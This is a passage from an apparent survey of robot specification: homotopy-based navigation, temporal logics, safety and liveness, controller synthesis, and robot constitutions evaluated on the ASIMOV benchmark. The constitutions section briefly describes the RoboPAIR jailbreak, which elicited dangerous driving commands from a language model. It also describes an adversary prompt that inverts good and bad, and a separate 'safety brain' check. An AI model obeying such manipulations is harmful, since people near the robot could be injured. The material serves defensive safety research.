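They added time as a third dimension, drawn as height above the floor plan, so a person walking across the room becomes a slanting column that runs from the bottom of the picture to the top. The robot cannot go over or under the column, so its paths still fall into separate classes, which also distinguish between crossing in front of someone and letting them go first. The researchers used homology, which they call almost equivalent to homotopy and easier to compute. Their method treats each column as a wire carrying an electric current and adds up the magnetic field along a closed loop, made up of the path under test and a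 straight line back to its start. The result is 1 or −1 if the loop encloses the wire and 0 if it doesn't. If the sign is ignored, each class becomes a list of zeros and ones, with one digit for each person, where 0 means that the path passes that person in the same way as the straight line would.

The network was trained on recordings of pedestrians in four places and tested on a fifth, and this was repeated until each of the five places had been used as the test. It picked the class of path that the recorded person took 95.1% of the time, compared with 77.2% for a rule that always picks the shortest path. Some of these cases were easy, since people who have started to pass someone on one side rarely switch to the other.

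In 50 simulated trips along a corridor with 12 pedestrians, the robot collided once. A robot with the same low-level planner but no choice of class also collided once, though its average acceleration was higher. The benefit was clearer in a laboratory test in which five people walked around a small room with the robot, without knowing which planner controlled it. All five were more comfortable with SHINE than with a planner that compared classes but preferred fast routes. The two planners passed people on the right about equally often (54% and 56% of the time), but SHINE let the person go first in 67% of crossings, compared with 40% for the other planner. The participants may therefore have cared more about being cut off than about which side the robot passed on.

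A person can read the list of zeros and ones and see how the robot plans to pass everyone in the room. The preference for one list over another is much harder to inspect because it comes from the training data rather than a written rule. The researchers warn that this preference may not suit places where people behave differently.

### Path instructions in ordinary language

People often give directions in topological terms, such as "go between the hotel and the shop". *Expressing Homotopic Requirements for Mobile Robot Navigation through Natural Language Instructions* (Yi, Howard and colleagues, 2016) translated such instructions into homotopy classes. The program parsed a sentence like "walk by the left of box 3" and matched it to one of a few spatial relations, including "left of", "between" and their negations. It then drew line segments on the map between the obstacles and out to the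 walls, centred on an obstacle mentioned in the sentence. These segments served the same purpose as the rays of a signature. Each relation became a rule about which segments the path had to cross or avoid. A planner then searched for the best path in each class that satisfied the rule.

The researchers trained the language component on five examples and tested the system in a simulator, with a small robot among three boxes and then nine. They report that its interpretations agreed with the training examples, which is little evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar wording. "Left" is also ambiguous, because the relations include "top of" and "bottom of", as on a printed map, so "left" apparently means the left of the map, which may be the robot's right.

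A single sentence often allowed several classes. "Avoid going in between box 3 and box 2" left three, and "go between box 5 and box 8" left four in the room with nine boxes. Yi and colleagues treat this as imprecision and suggest either taking the best of the paths or asking the person to choose. But a prohibition is meant to leave options open. Someone who says "don't go between the chairs" may not care which other way the robot goes, in which case trajectories in all the remaining classes are acceptable. Asking makes sense when the speaker had one route in mind and didn't describe it fully.

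A sketch is another way for an untrained person to indicate a class of paths. Ranganeni and colleagues asked a user to draw rough routes on a floor plan for a two-legged robot. In one case, the shortest route to the goal ran through a gap between two desks that was too narrow for the robot, and an ordinary planner wasted a lot of time looking for footsteps there. Unsure whether the robot would fit, the user drew one route through the gap and another around the desks. With these two hints, the planner found a path about 463 times faster. The drawings only guided the search, so the robot could still take a path that nobody had drawn.

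### Why a robot must sometimes pick a side

When there is an obstacle, a designer can't avoid choosing a side by writing one smooth rule that tells the robot which way to move from every point on the floor, because no such rule works from every starting point. Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, illustrates this with a dog that wants to reach a cat on the far side of an obstacle. The dog should go left from some positions and right from others, so somewhere between them its decision has to change abruptly.

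The winding number can be used to prove that no rule brings a robot to a *stable* goal from every starting point around a table if the direction of movement depends only on the robot's position and changes continuously with it. A goal is stable if a small push there causes only a small departure. If such a rule existed, a ring of robots standing around the table could all follow it. Robots that start close together stay close together for any given length of time, so the ring would move and stretch but never break, and it would never pass through the table. Its winding number about the table would therefore stay at 1. But after enough time, all the robots would be close to the goal, and the ring would fit into a small area beside the table, where its winding number would be 0, which is a contradiction.

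The result is false without the stability condition. The rule "always go anticlockwise around the table, and slow to a halt at the goal" is continuous and gets the robot to the goal from every starting point, but it isn't stable, because a robot nudged slightly past the goal goes all the way around the table again.

Sontag credits the general theorem to the mathematician John Milnor. It states that the set of starting points from which a system settles at a stable goal must have the same topology as ordinary space without holes. For robots that steer around obstacles, *Topology-aware planning under linear temporal logic constraints* (Guralnik, Wang and Dixon, 2025) cites work by Koditschek and Rimon from 1990. It also cites a related result that Michael Farber published in 2003, about planners that calculate the whole path in advance. Such a planner can make the path vary continuously with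 both the start and the goal only if the space is *contractible*, meaning it can shrink to a point within itself. A floor with a table in the middle isn't contractible.

The designer of a specification for a room with an obstacle therefore has to give up at least one of four things: success from every starting point, a stable goal, continuous control, or a rule without memory. One option is to accept some bad starting points. According to *Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance* (2023), a continuous rule of this kind produces at least one point per obstacle where the robot can balance and stall, so at best the robot succeeds from almost everywhere. A safety filter can cause a similar stall. If the policy steers the robot straight towards a goal directly behind the child, the filter removes the forward movement. No sideways movement is left,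 so the robot stops half a metre from the child and stays there.

Another option is to let the decision change abruptly at a dividing line, so that the robot goes left from one side of the line and right from the other. Near the line, however, a small error in the robot's measured position might make it switch repeatedly. Remembering the last decision helps. SHINE, for instance, reduces the estimated cost of the class of paths it chose a moment earlier, so it switches only when another class has a clearly lower estimated cost.

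Elamvazhuthi (2026), in *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds*, keeps the rule smooth and adds random movement. This noise is strong far from the goal and vanishes at the goal, so it gets a stalled robot moving again without disturbing it once it arrives. He proves that the robot reaches the goal with probability 1, but not within any set time, and it may stay trapped for a long time near an obstacle with a hollow in it. In the mathematical model, the robot can also hit the edge of an obstacle and bounce off, which would be unacceptable if it were carrying a full kettle.

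A rule about sides can solve the problem too. If the table is the only obstacle, "never cross ray 1" works like a wall from the table to the edge of the room. The rest of the floor has no hole, so one continuous rule can cover all of it. The jump is still there, but the person who wrote the rule chose its location. Two robots a few centimetres apart on either side of the ray may take very different routes.

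### Adding a distance

A path that passes 1 mm to the left of the child and one that passes 2 m to the left are in the same homotopy class, as are a slow walk and a sprint along the same line. A topological rule can therefore require the robot to pass behind the child, but keeping the child from getting scalded also requires limits on distance and speed.

Imran, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Homotopy-Guided Potential Games for Congestion-Aware Navigation*, use a single inequality to set both the side on which a robot passes a neighbour and the clearance it keeps. Their planner first chooses a homotopy class and a rough path for each robot. For every time step, it then draws a straight line separating the robot's position on this path from each neighbour, one metre from the neighbour's centre, and the robot must stay on its own side of the line. The line's direction determines the passing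 side, and its position sets the clearance.

They compared this with a planner that also required one metre between robots but didn't consider classes. In 100 simulated scenarios with three robots, the closest approach averaged 2.53 m with classes and 2.06 m without. With classes, the robots finished about 9% sooner, although their paths were 3% longer. In a physical trial with two robots and a person who walked unpredictably, the new planner found a way round the person, while the older planner's software crashed. The method works only for small groups, because the number of combinations of classes grows quickly as robots are added. With three robots, each update took less than a twentieth of a second on average, but with six it took more than a second, which is too long for a planner that works in steps of a tenth of a second.

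The minimum distance also affects which classes of path exist. Suppose the child stands 0.8 m from the table and the robot, which is 0.5 m wide, carries the kettle above its centre. If the kettle must stay 0.5 m from the child, the robot's centre has to be at least 0.5 m from the child and 0.25 m from the table, which leaves 5 cm to spare. If the household raises the minimum to 0.6 m, the robot no longer fits. The child and the table then count as one obstacle, and no path can satisfy an instruction to go between them.

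## Rules about order and timing

A robot could follow the same route through the kitchen at the same speed on two trips and break the rule "turn the stove off before leaving the room" on only one of them. The rule depends on the order of two events, and neither a distance nor a homotopy class shows when the stove was turned off. *Temporal logic* expresses such rules as formulas about what must be true always, eventually, next, or until something else happens.

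### Formulas about a stove

The smallest unit is an *atomic proposition*, a true-or-false statement that does not break down into simpler ones. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) gives "the traffic light is green" as an atomic proposition and "the traffic light is either green or red" as one that is not atomic. For the kettle robot we need four: *on* (the stove is on), *in* (the robot is in the kitchen), *boiling* (the kettle holds boiling water) and *near* (the child is within a metre of the kettle).

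The labelling function assigns to each state the set of propositions that hold in it. Formulas are evaluated on these labels even when the labels are wrong. As the robot moves, the labels form a sequence called a *trace*. If the robot turns off the stove and leaves, the trace is {*in*, *on*}, {*in*}, { }, and the last label repeats forever because the theory is simplest when all traces are infinite.

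*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) combines propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and four operators for time:

| Formula | Name | True at a given step if |
|---|---|---|
| $\Box p$ | always | $p$ holds now and at every later step |
| $\Diamond p$ | eventually | $p$ holds now or at some later step |
| $\bigcirc p$ | next | $p$ holds at the next step |
| $p\ \mathcal{U}\ q$ | until | $q$ holds now or later, and $p$ holds at every step before then |

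Three rules for the robot might be

$$\Box\,\neg(\mathit{boiling} \wedge \mathit{near}), \qquad \Box(\mathit{on} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\neg \mathit{on}), \qquad \mathit{in}\ \,\mathcal{U}\ \neg \mathit{on}.$$

One rule requires a robot to keep boiling water at least a metre from a child. Another, which *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives as an example of a household safety rule, requires that whenever the stove is on, it eventually goes off. A robot could relight the burner a second after turning it off and still satisfy the stove rule, as long as it turned the burner off again each time.

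The third formula requires the robot to stay in the kitchen until the stove is off, which looks like a fair rendering of "turn the stove off before leaving the room". But if the stove is off when the robot starts work, the formula is already true at the first step and requires nothing afterwards. The robot could then light the stove, boil the kettle and leave with the burner on. The stricter formula $\Box(\mathit{on} \rightarrow \mathit{in})$ prevents this by requiring the robot to be in the kitchen whenever the stove is on, but now the robot breaks the rule if someone else lights the stove while it is in the garden. A better formula looks only at the moments when the robot leaves:

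$$\Box\big((\mathit{in} \wedge \bigcirc\neg \mathit{in}) \rightarrow \neg \mathit{on}\big).$$

If the robot is in the kitchen at one step and outside at the next, the stove must be off at the first of those steps. This rule is probably closest to what the household meant.

The meaning of "next" in a formula depends on how steps are defined. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives an office robot the rule $\Box(\mathit{kitchen} \rightarrow \bigcirc\,\mathit{room})$, which requires it to visit the meeting room straight after the kitchen. In the paper's main definition, a new step starts only when some label changes. If the software instead read the labels ten times a second, the same formula would give the robot a tenth of a second to get from the kitchen to the meeting room. The order of the symbols also matters. The same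 robot is supposed to avoid an epoxy floor, which is written $\Box\neg\mathit{epoxy}$. The tutorial's formula instead contains $\neg\Box\,\mathit{epoxy}$, which only requires the robot to be off the epoxy at some point.

### Safety and liveness

If the kettle comes too close to the child, a recording proves that the robot broke the rule to keep it away. If the stove has been on for an hour, nobody can yet say that the robot has broken the rule to turn it off eventually, because it might still do so. In 1977 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport distinguished *safety* properties, which forbid something bad, from *liveness* properties, which require something good to happen eventually. In *Defining Liveness* (1985), Alpern and Schneider formally defined liveness and proved that every rule about single traces combines a safety property with a liveness property.

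Alpern and Schneider define a property $P$ as a set of infinite sequences, which here means the set of traces that satisfy the rule. $P$ is a safety property if every trace outside $P$ has a finite beginning with no continuation in $P$. $P$ is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation in $P$.

The theorem uses a distance between traces. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, who checked their proofs by computer, write it as

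$$d(\sigma,\tau) = 2^{-n},$$

where $n$ is the number of steps for which $\sigma$ and $\tau$ agree before they first differ (and $d = 0$ if they never do). Two traces that agree for ten steps are 1/1024 apart. This is a proper metric: if $\sigma$ agrees with $\tau$ for ten steps and $\tau$ agrees with $\upsilon$ for six, then $\sigma$ and $\upsilon$ agree for at least six.

Given a metric on traces, a set of traces is *closed* if it contains every trace it comes arbitrarily close to. The set of traces that satisfy $\mathit{in}\ \mathcal{U}\ \neg\mathit{on}$ is not closed. A robot that waits by the lit stove for $n$ steps, then turns it off and stays in the kitchen, satisfies the formula for every $n$. As $n$ grows, its trace approaches that of a robot that waits by the lit stove for ever. That trace does not satisfy the formula, because "until" requires the stove to go off at some point.

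The closed sets are exactly the safety properties. Suppose $P$ is a safety property that contains traces arbitrarily close to a trace $\sigma$. Then for every $n$, some trace in $P$ shares the first $n$ steps of $\sigma$, so every finite beginning of $\sigma$ can be extended to a trace in $P$. By the definition of safety, $\sigma$ is in $P$, so $P$ is closed. Conversely, if $P$ is closed and $\sigma$ is outside it, then for some $n$ every trace in $P$ is at least $2^{-n}$ away from $\sigma$. No trace in $P$ shares its first $n+1$ steps with $\sigma$, so those steps of $\sigma$ are the finite beginning that the definition requires.

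A set of traces is *dense* if it contains traces arbitrarily close to every trace. For any trace and any $n$, a liveness property contains a trace with the same first $n$ steps, which is at most $2^{-n}$ away. The dense sets are therefore exactly the liveness properties.

For the theorem itself, let $\overline{P}$ be the *closure* of $P$, meaning $P$ together with all the traces it comes arbitrarily close to. $\overline{P}$ is closed, so it is a safety property. Let $L$ contain everything in $P$ and everything outside $\overline{P}$. The only traces in both $\overline{P}$ and $L$ are those in $P$, so

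$$P = \overline{P} \cap L.$$

We now show that $L$ is a liveness property, meaning that every finite beginning has a continuation in $L$. If a beginning has a continuation in $P$, that continuation is also in $L$. Otherwise, no member of $P$ starts with that beginning, so all its continuations are outside $\overline{P}$ and therefore in $L$.

The safety part of $\mathit{in}\ \mathcal{U}\ \neg\mathit{on}$ is "don't leave if the stove has been on the whole time", and a robot that waits forever satisfies it. The liveness part can be "the stove is eventually off".

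### What a recording can settle

Amjad and colleagues work out which rules a monitor can decide after watching for a finite time. Their definitions give the following results for the stove and the kettle.

| Rule | Can a finite recording prove that the robot kept it? | Can a finite recording prove that the robot broke it? |
|---|---|---|
| Boiling water is never near the child | no | yes, and every breach shows |
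| The stove eventually goes off | yes | no |
| Whenever the stove is on, it later goes off | no | no |
| The robot stays in until the stove is off | yes | yes, but it may also stay undecided for ever |
| The stove goes off within 600 steps | yes | yes, by step 600 at the latest |

The third rule is the hardest to monitor. You can't tell from any recording, however long, whether the rule is satisfied or broken, because the stove might stay off from then on, which would satisfy it, or stay on forever, which would break it.

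A safety filter cannot enforce "eventually turn off the stove" by replacing unsafe actions, because a robot that keeps postponing the job never takes an action that breaks the rule. Adding a deadline solves this by changing the rule from a liveness property to a safety property.

The terms "safety" and "liveness" can be misleading because they don't indicate how dangerous a violation would be. "The stove eventually goes off" is a liveness property, though a house may burn down if the robot violates it. "Serve requests in the order in which they arrive" is one of Alpern and Schneider's examples of a safety property, though breaking that rule is often not dangerous. Sogokon and colleagues note that what engineers call safety-critical requirements also include deadlines, reaching a target and not oscillating.

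### Deadlines and margins

*Signal temporal logic* (STL) adds deadlines. Maler and Nickovic introduced it in 2004 for monitoring continuous signals. Its basic statements are inequalities of the form $\mu(x) \ge 0$, where $\mu$ is a function of the state, and its temporal operators have time intervals. With times in seconds, $\Diamond_{[0,600]}$ means "at some time in the next ten minutes", and $\Box_{[0,3]}(\mathrm{dist} - 0.5 \ge 0)$ means that the kettle stays at least half a metre from the child for the next three seconds.

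A formula in STL also has a *robustness value* $\rho$, which measures by how much a trajectory satisfies or violates it. The calculation follows the structure of the formula:

$$\begin{aligned}
\rho(\mu \ge 0,\ t) &= \mu(x(t)), & \rho(\neg\varphi,\ t) &= -\rho(\varphi,t),\\
\rho(\varphi \wedge \psi,\ t) &= \min\{\rho(\varphi,t),\ \rho(\psi,t)\}, & \rho(\varphi \vee \psi,\ t) &= \max\{\rho(\varphi,t),\ \rho(\psi,t)\},\\
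\rho(\Box_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\ t) &= \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi,t'), & \rho(\Diamond_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\ t) &= \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi,t').
\end{aligned}$$

"Always" takes the minimum value over time because the condition must hold at every moment, and "eventually" takes the maximum because the condition needs to hold at only one. A positive result means that the trajectory satisfies the formula, and a negative result means that the trajectory violates it.

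Suppose the distance between kettle and child, measured once a second, is 1.2, 0.9, 0.65 and 0.8 m. Subtracting 0.5 gives 0.7, 0.4, 0.15 and 0.3. The smallest of these, 0.15 m, is the robustness value of "always at least 0.5 m away". If each measurement is wrong by less than 15 cm, the robot still kept the rule at all four moments. *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021) measures the size of a disturbance by the largest error at any single moment, not the sum of the errors, so all four measurements may be off by 14 cm at once.

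The tolerance for errors in position is smaller, because if the camera misplaces both the kettle and the child by up to 7.5 cm, the distance between them can be wrong by 15 cm. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves a general version of this. If the functions $\mu$ are *Lipschitz*, meaning their output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the state, then so is the robustness value. A small disturbance therefore can't cause a large drop in robustness. Whether a disturbance counts as small depends on the metric on the states, so Fainekos and Pappas defined robustness for signals in metric spaces in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*.

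The calculated value can understate how much error a statement tolerates. "The distance is at least 0.5 m or at most 0.6 m" is true at every distance, so no error could make it false, but at 0.55 m the calculated value is only 0.05.

It also leaves out what happened between the measurements. If the gap can change by up to 1 m/s, the child could have come within 23 cm of the kettle between the third and fourth readings without changing either reading. A margin in metres doesn't cover delays either. If the robot turns off the stove one second before a ten-minute deadline, a two-second delay would break the rule. *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) treats such shifts in time separately from errors in the signal's values.

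### Building a controller from a formula

Engineers can check a finished robot against a formula, or they can have software construct a controller that satisfies the formula, which is called *synthesis*. Tumova and colleagues describe the basic synthesis method for LTL in four steps. We can follow these steps for a robot that must stay in the kitchen until the stove is off and must eventually leave.

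The first step translates the formula into a *Büchi automaton*, a machine that reads a trace one label at a time and tracks progress. Three stages are enough here: the stove has been on the whole time, the stove has been off at some point, and the robot has left after that. The automaton has no move from the first stage for a robot that leaves with the stove on. It accepts a trace if it visits an accepting stage infinitely often. Here the accepting stage is the third, and the automaton stays there once it reaches it.

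The second step combines the automaton with a model of the robot. A crude model has four states, since the robot is in or out and the stove is on or off. Pairing these with the three stages makes a graph of 12 nodes. Its arrows are the actions that are both physically possible and allowed by the automaton.

In the third step, the software searches this graph for a path that leads into a loop containing an accepting stage. It finds "turn off the stove, walk out", followed by the loop "stay out". In the last step, it reads off the actions along the path. These actions are the controller. If no such path exists, no sequence of actions in the model satisfies the formula.

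A failed search can reveal that the rules conflict, but the method can't determine which rule should take priority. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues cite two rules from Singapore's driving handbooks. One recommends leaving a gap of one metre when passing a parked car, and the other prohibits drivers from crossing a solid double white line. If a car is parked badly in a narrow lane, another car can't get past without breaking one of these rules.

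The automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, although Tumova and colleagues say it is usually much smaller than this worst case. The model is often the greater problem, since each additional yes-or-no fact about the kitchen doubles the model's number of states.

For STL and continuous movement, the software usually uses optimisation instead to find the trajectory with the highest robustness value. One approach introduces a yes-or-no variable for each moment at which an "eventually" might come true. It can find the best trajectory if the rest of the problem is simple enough, but the number of variables grows with the length of the trajectory. Another approach replaces the minimum and maximum with smooth approximations. This is faster, but the result may be a trajectory that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

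Yüksel and Aksaray (2026), in *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, apply STL to a pretrained neural network. The network receives an instruction such as "find the TV remote", and a separate formula requires the robot to reach a charger within 60 time steps. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every available action. For each action, the software simulates taking that action and then following a fallback policy designed only to satisfy the formula. If the resulting trajectory violates the formula, the software sets the action's probability to zero.

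Suppose the network assigns probability 0.5 to driving ahead, 0.3 to turning left and 0.2 to turning right, and driving ahead would put the charger out of reach. The filter rules out driving ahead, so the robot turns left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4. Early on, the filter allows almost any action, so the robot can look for the remote. A filter that predicts only one step ahead could not enforce the rule this way, because moving away from the charger doesn't break the rule until the last few steps.

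### What the guarantee assumes

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues say the main limitation is that the proof is about the model and not the actual system. Yüksel and Aksaray's guarantee holds if the robot moves exactly as the equations predict, nothing else in the building moves, and the software has the floor plan and the charger's location. They tested the method in simulation. In a real house, a child could block the only doorway at step 50, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

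Designers can include the child in the model. The search then becomes a game in which the child is the opponent, and the software looks for a strategy that works against every move the model allows. If the child can always relight the stove, the robot may have no such strategy, so designers often add an assumption. The formula then has the form

$$\varphi_{\text{assumption}} \rightarrow \varphi_{\text{goal}},$$

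for example "if nobody else touches the stove, it will be off whenever the robot leaves". An "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false. As soon as the child touches the stove, the robot satisfies the formula whatever it does, including walking out with the burner on. The proof remains valid but no longer protects anyone.

A check can also miss a hazard when the model leaves out relevant detail. Zhan and colleagues checked language models' plans for household tasks against LTL formulas, then checked simulated movements in greater physical detail. For GPT-5.5, 89.9% of plans were safe on 91 long tasks, and 67.3% of movements were safe on the full set of tasks. The gap is only a rough indication because the two sets of tasks differ, but some of the hazards appear only in the movements. For example, the plan step "Put down the phone" doesn't show that the robot will put it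 where it gets wet. Zhan and colleagues left out rules with deadlines because current household simulators do not keep time accurately enough.

### Rules that need more than one run

LTL and STL formulas apply to one run at a time. "It must always be possible for the robot to get back to the stove" is a rule about runs that may never happen, and LTL can't express it. Suppose one robot can move freely between the hall and the kitchen, where the stove is, and another is locked in the hall. Both start in the hall. Every run of the locked robot is also a possible run of the free one, since the free robot can stay in the hall. So if all runs of the free robot satisfy an LTL formula, all runs of the locked robot satisfy it too. But only the free robot satisfies the rule, so no LTL formula is equivalent to the rule.

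*Computation tree logic* (CTL) can express this rule because its formulas describe the tree of all possible futures. It adds A, "on every path", and E, "on at least one path", to the operators for time, with G for "always" and F for "eventually". The rule becomes

$$\mathsf{AG}\,\mathsf{EF}\ \mathit{atStove},$$

meaning that from every state the robot can reach, at least one path leads to the stove. CTL isn't simply stronger, however. Sogokon and colleagues point out that it cannot express the LTL formula $\Diamond\Box\,p$, "from some point on, $p$ holds for ever". A combined logic, CTL\*, covers both.

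To use CTL on robots run by language models, Zhan and colleagues merge several simulated runs into a tree. The tree contains only the futures that occurred in the simulations, so checking it can reveal a violation but can't prove there are none.

A rule such as "Spill the kettle on at most one trip in 10,000" limits a probability, so a single run, with or without a spill, cannot show whether the robot follows it. Aviation authorities set similar limits, in deaths per 100,000 flight hours. Probabilistic versions of CTL and STL can state such limits exactly, but checking them requires a model of how likely each outcome is. Zhan and colleagues ruled out such checks because nobody has a workable model of the probabilities behind a language model's outputs.

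Other rules, which computer scientists call *hyperproperties*, compare one run with another. Sogokon and colleagues give the example "Take the shortest safe route." A recording of the robot's trip shows that it arrived and hit nothing, but whether the route was the shortest depends on all the routes it could have taken. A household might also want to keep visitors from working out from the robot's movements whether anyone is asleep upstairs. The robot would have to move the same way in both cases, and nobody can check that from one evening's recording. Some extended logics can express such comparisons, including a version of STL called HyperSTL.

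### "Soon" and "carefully"

No operator in any of these logics means "soon". To write "turn the stove off soon", someone has to replace "soon" with a time limit, such as the ten minutes (600 seconds) in $\Diamond_{[0,600]}\,\neg\mathit{on}$. The robot may then use all ten minutes every time. Engineers sometimes give two numbers, one for what they will accept and one for what they want. Sogokon and colleagues quote sample requirements for a spacecraft whose pointing error must be below 1 degree "as a threshold" and 0.08 degrees "as an objective". For the stove, the threshold might be ten minutes and the objective one minute.

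Specifying "carefully" takes more than one number. A designer might require that while the robot carries a hot kettle, its tilt stay below 10 degrees, its speed below 0.5 m/s and its acceleration below 0.5 m/s². A signal temporal logic (STL) formula can easily express all three limits. But the robot could satisfy them and still leave the kettle on a tablecloth that a child can pull, unless the designer has thought of that hazard and added a rule against it.

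Even a sensible deadline may suit only some situations. Ten minutes is far too long for a gas burner left on under an empty pan, but too short for a stew that needs two hours. The designer can add a proposition *cooking* and apply the deadline only when it is false. Someone then has to decide whether a forgotten pan still counts as cooking.

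## What rules in ordinary language add

A household could tell the robot, "Don't leave the stove on when nobody's using it", and let a language model judge each case, instead of deciding in advance whether a forgotten pan counts as cooking. The instruction then covers cases nobody anticipated, but the household doesn't know beforehand which ones the model will count as using the stove.

### How a robot constitution works

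Ahn and colleagues wrote the rules in their office robots' constitution by hand. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind generated constitutions automatically and used them to check instructions one at a time. A model receives the constitution, a camera image, a sentence or two of context and the proposed instruction, and answers whether the instruction violates the constitution. It also gives a reason, cites the relevant rule and, if it finds a violation, writes a safer instruction, called a "fix".

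The fix is useful because refusing is not always safe. If a robot refuses to leave the kitchen while the stove is on, but does nothing else, the stove stays on. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) points out that safeguards which block actions also halt the task, and that in many household accidents the instruction is harmless and the danger appears later, as when a child runs in after the robot has been told to bring the kettle. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) likewise criticises tests that only let a model accept or refuse.

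Sermanet and colleagues tried the check on live video. A user told the model to use the tool on the left, a knife, on whatever was on the chopping board. The model found no violation when a banana was on the board, but when a hand was there, it cited rule 29, against harming living things, and proposed moving the hand away.

They suggest running the check in a separate "safety brain" between the planning model and the motors, so that tricking the planner isn't enough. They haven't built this, but they tested a second model on dangerous commands that an earlier attack, RoboPAIR, had tricked a language model into giving. The commands covered seven driving situations, such as hitting a pedestrian or driving off a bridge. With no constitution, the second model judged five of the seven correctly. It got all seven right, still with no constitution, when the prompt told it to reason step by step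 and reminded it that the situation was real. With one 24-rule constitution, it got all seven right without those additions. Much of the protection therefore came from simply having a second check.

The study left out RoboPAIR's text-only attacks. A rule about bombs won't help a robot with a bomb on its back if its only information is a message calling the parcel a cake.

### How the ASIMOV benchmark was made

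To compare constitutions, the researchers needed situations for which people had already judged the right answer. They built the ASIMOV benchmark largely from generated material, because it would be unsafe to stage and photograph hazards such as a toddler beside a running chainsaw.

The images started as frames from videos of everyday tasks, filmed by one-armed mobile robots and by people wearing head cameras. Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed a change that would make each scene riskier, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made the change. Gemini then wrote several contexts for each new image and, for each context, desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions, along with rules to prevent the undesirable ones. One rule was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being."

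Many of the bad instructions sound bad even without the picture, so the researchers collected 59 more scenes by hand in which the picture is needed to judge the instruction. For example, "Place finger under this" may be harmless or harmful, depending on what "this" is.

Another part of the benchmark is based on short notes about injuries, such as a burn from a hot iron or a nail through the foot, which a US monitoring system collects from the emergency departments of about 100 hospitals. Gemini turned reports from 2023 into first-person situations with actions that would make an injury more or less likely. In one, a school caretaker has just mopped a corridor and can either put out "Wet Floor" signs or leave without them. To make some questions harder, Gemini added a detail that should reverse the answer. The last part consists of ethical dilemmas, many of them from science fiction.

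People then voted on whether actions were desirable, a broader question than whether they were safe. The validation data contain 2,273 actions and 1,140 human labels, while the 2.9 million actions in the training data have none. The *alignment rate* is the percentage of a model's yes-or-no answers that match the human ones, and guessing gives about 50%.

The generated constitutions use rules from the training pictures. One method is to go through a long list of rules and add each one only if it is new and doesn't conflict with those already chosen. A language model can then revise the rules through *auto-amendment*, in which it invents a case where a rule gives the wrong result, rewrites the rule to handle that case, and repeats. For example, Asimov's First Law could stop a robot surgeon from operating, because an operation injures the patient. An amendment about minimising harm allows the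 surgery.

### What the 84.3% measures

Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions using Gemini 1.5 Pro. The highest alignment rate was 84.3%, averaged across two conditions. In the normal condition, the model just answers the questions. In the adversary condition, the prompt also tells it to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow its constitution strictly.

| Constitution | Characters | Normal | Adversary | Average |
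|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Two lines titled "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules from pictures | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 rules, amended five times | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
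| 128 rules from pictures, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

In the normal condition, the constitution with the highest average improved on having no constitution by only about four percentage points. Its lead was much larger in the adversary condition, but there a model without a constitution receives a prompt to give wrong answers and nothing that overrides it. The comparison is also slightly unfair to that model because it had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable, which the researchers consider more ambiguous than whether the instruction breaks a written rule.

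Auto-amendment raised the average for one set of 32 rules from 68.7% to 80.6%. Before amendment, those rules did worse in the normal condition than having no rules. But ten rounds of amendment lowered the average for Asimov's Three Laws from 75.1% to 67.7%.

The length of the constitution made little difference in the normal condition. The three words "Do no harm" scored 86.3%, and the two lines titled "Good Person" scored higher than the 128 rules. Sermanet and colleagues suspect that such scores reflect the model more than the constitution, since three words carry little information. The differences are also small, and with 1,140 labels, chance can move a score by about two points in either direction.

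Longer constitutions tended to do better in the adversary condition. The researchers attribute this to vague rules relying on the model's own idea of good and bad, which a rule such as "Do not exit the fenced area" does not do. An engineer could also write the fence rule as a safe set without losing anything. If the researchers are right, the rules that hold up best when the model reading them has been corrupted are those that most resemble formulas.

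The 128-rule constitution is about 50,000 words long, and the model has to process all of it at every check. The 32 rules from science fiction scored within two points of it, though they are only one twenty-fourth as long.

### Later versions and newer models

The second version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, appeared in September 2025. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes its 319 written situations, 287 generated videos and 164 images that test whether a model respects a robot's physical limits. In one written situation, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model must identify the most likely injury, rate its severity and state what effect telling the grandmother immediately would have.

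GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 correctly identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging what an action would do, and the top models scored 74% on that task. When the danger appeared in a video instead of a text, accuracy was 40 percentage points lower for GPT-5 and 27 lower for Claude. The drop was smaller for Gemini, which also helped write the test material.

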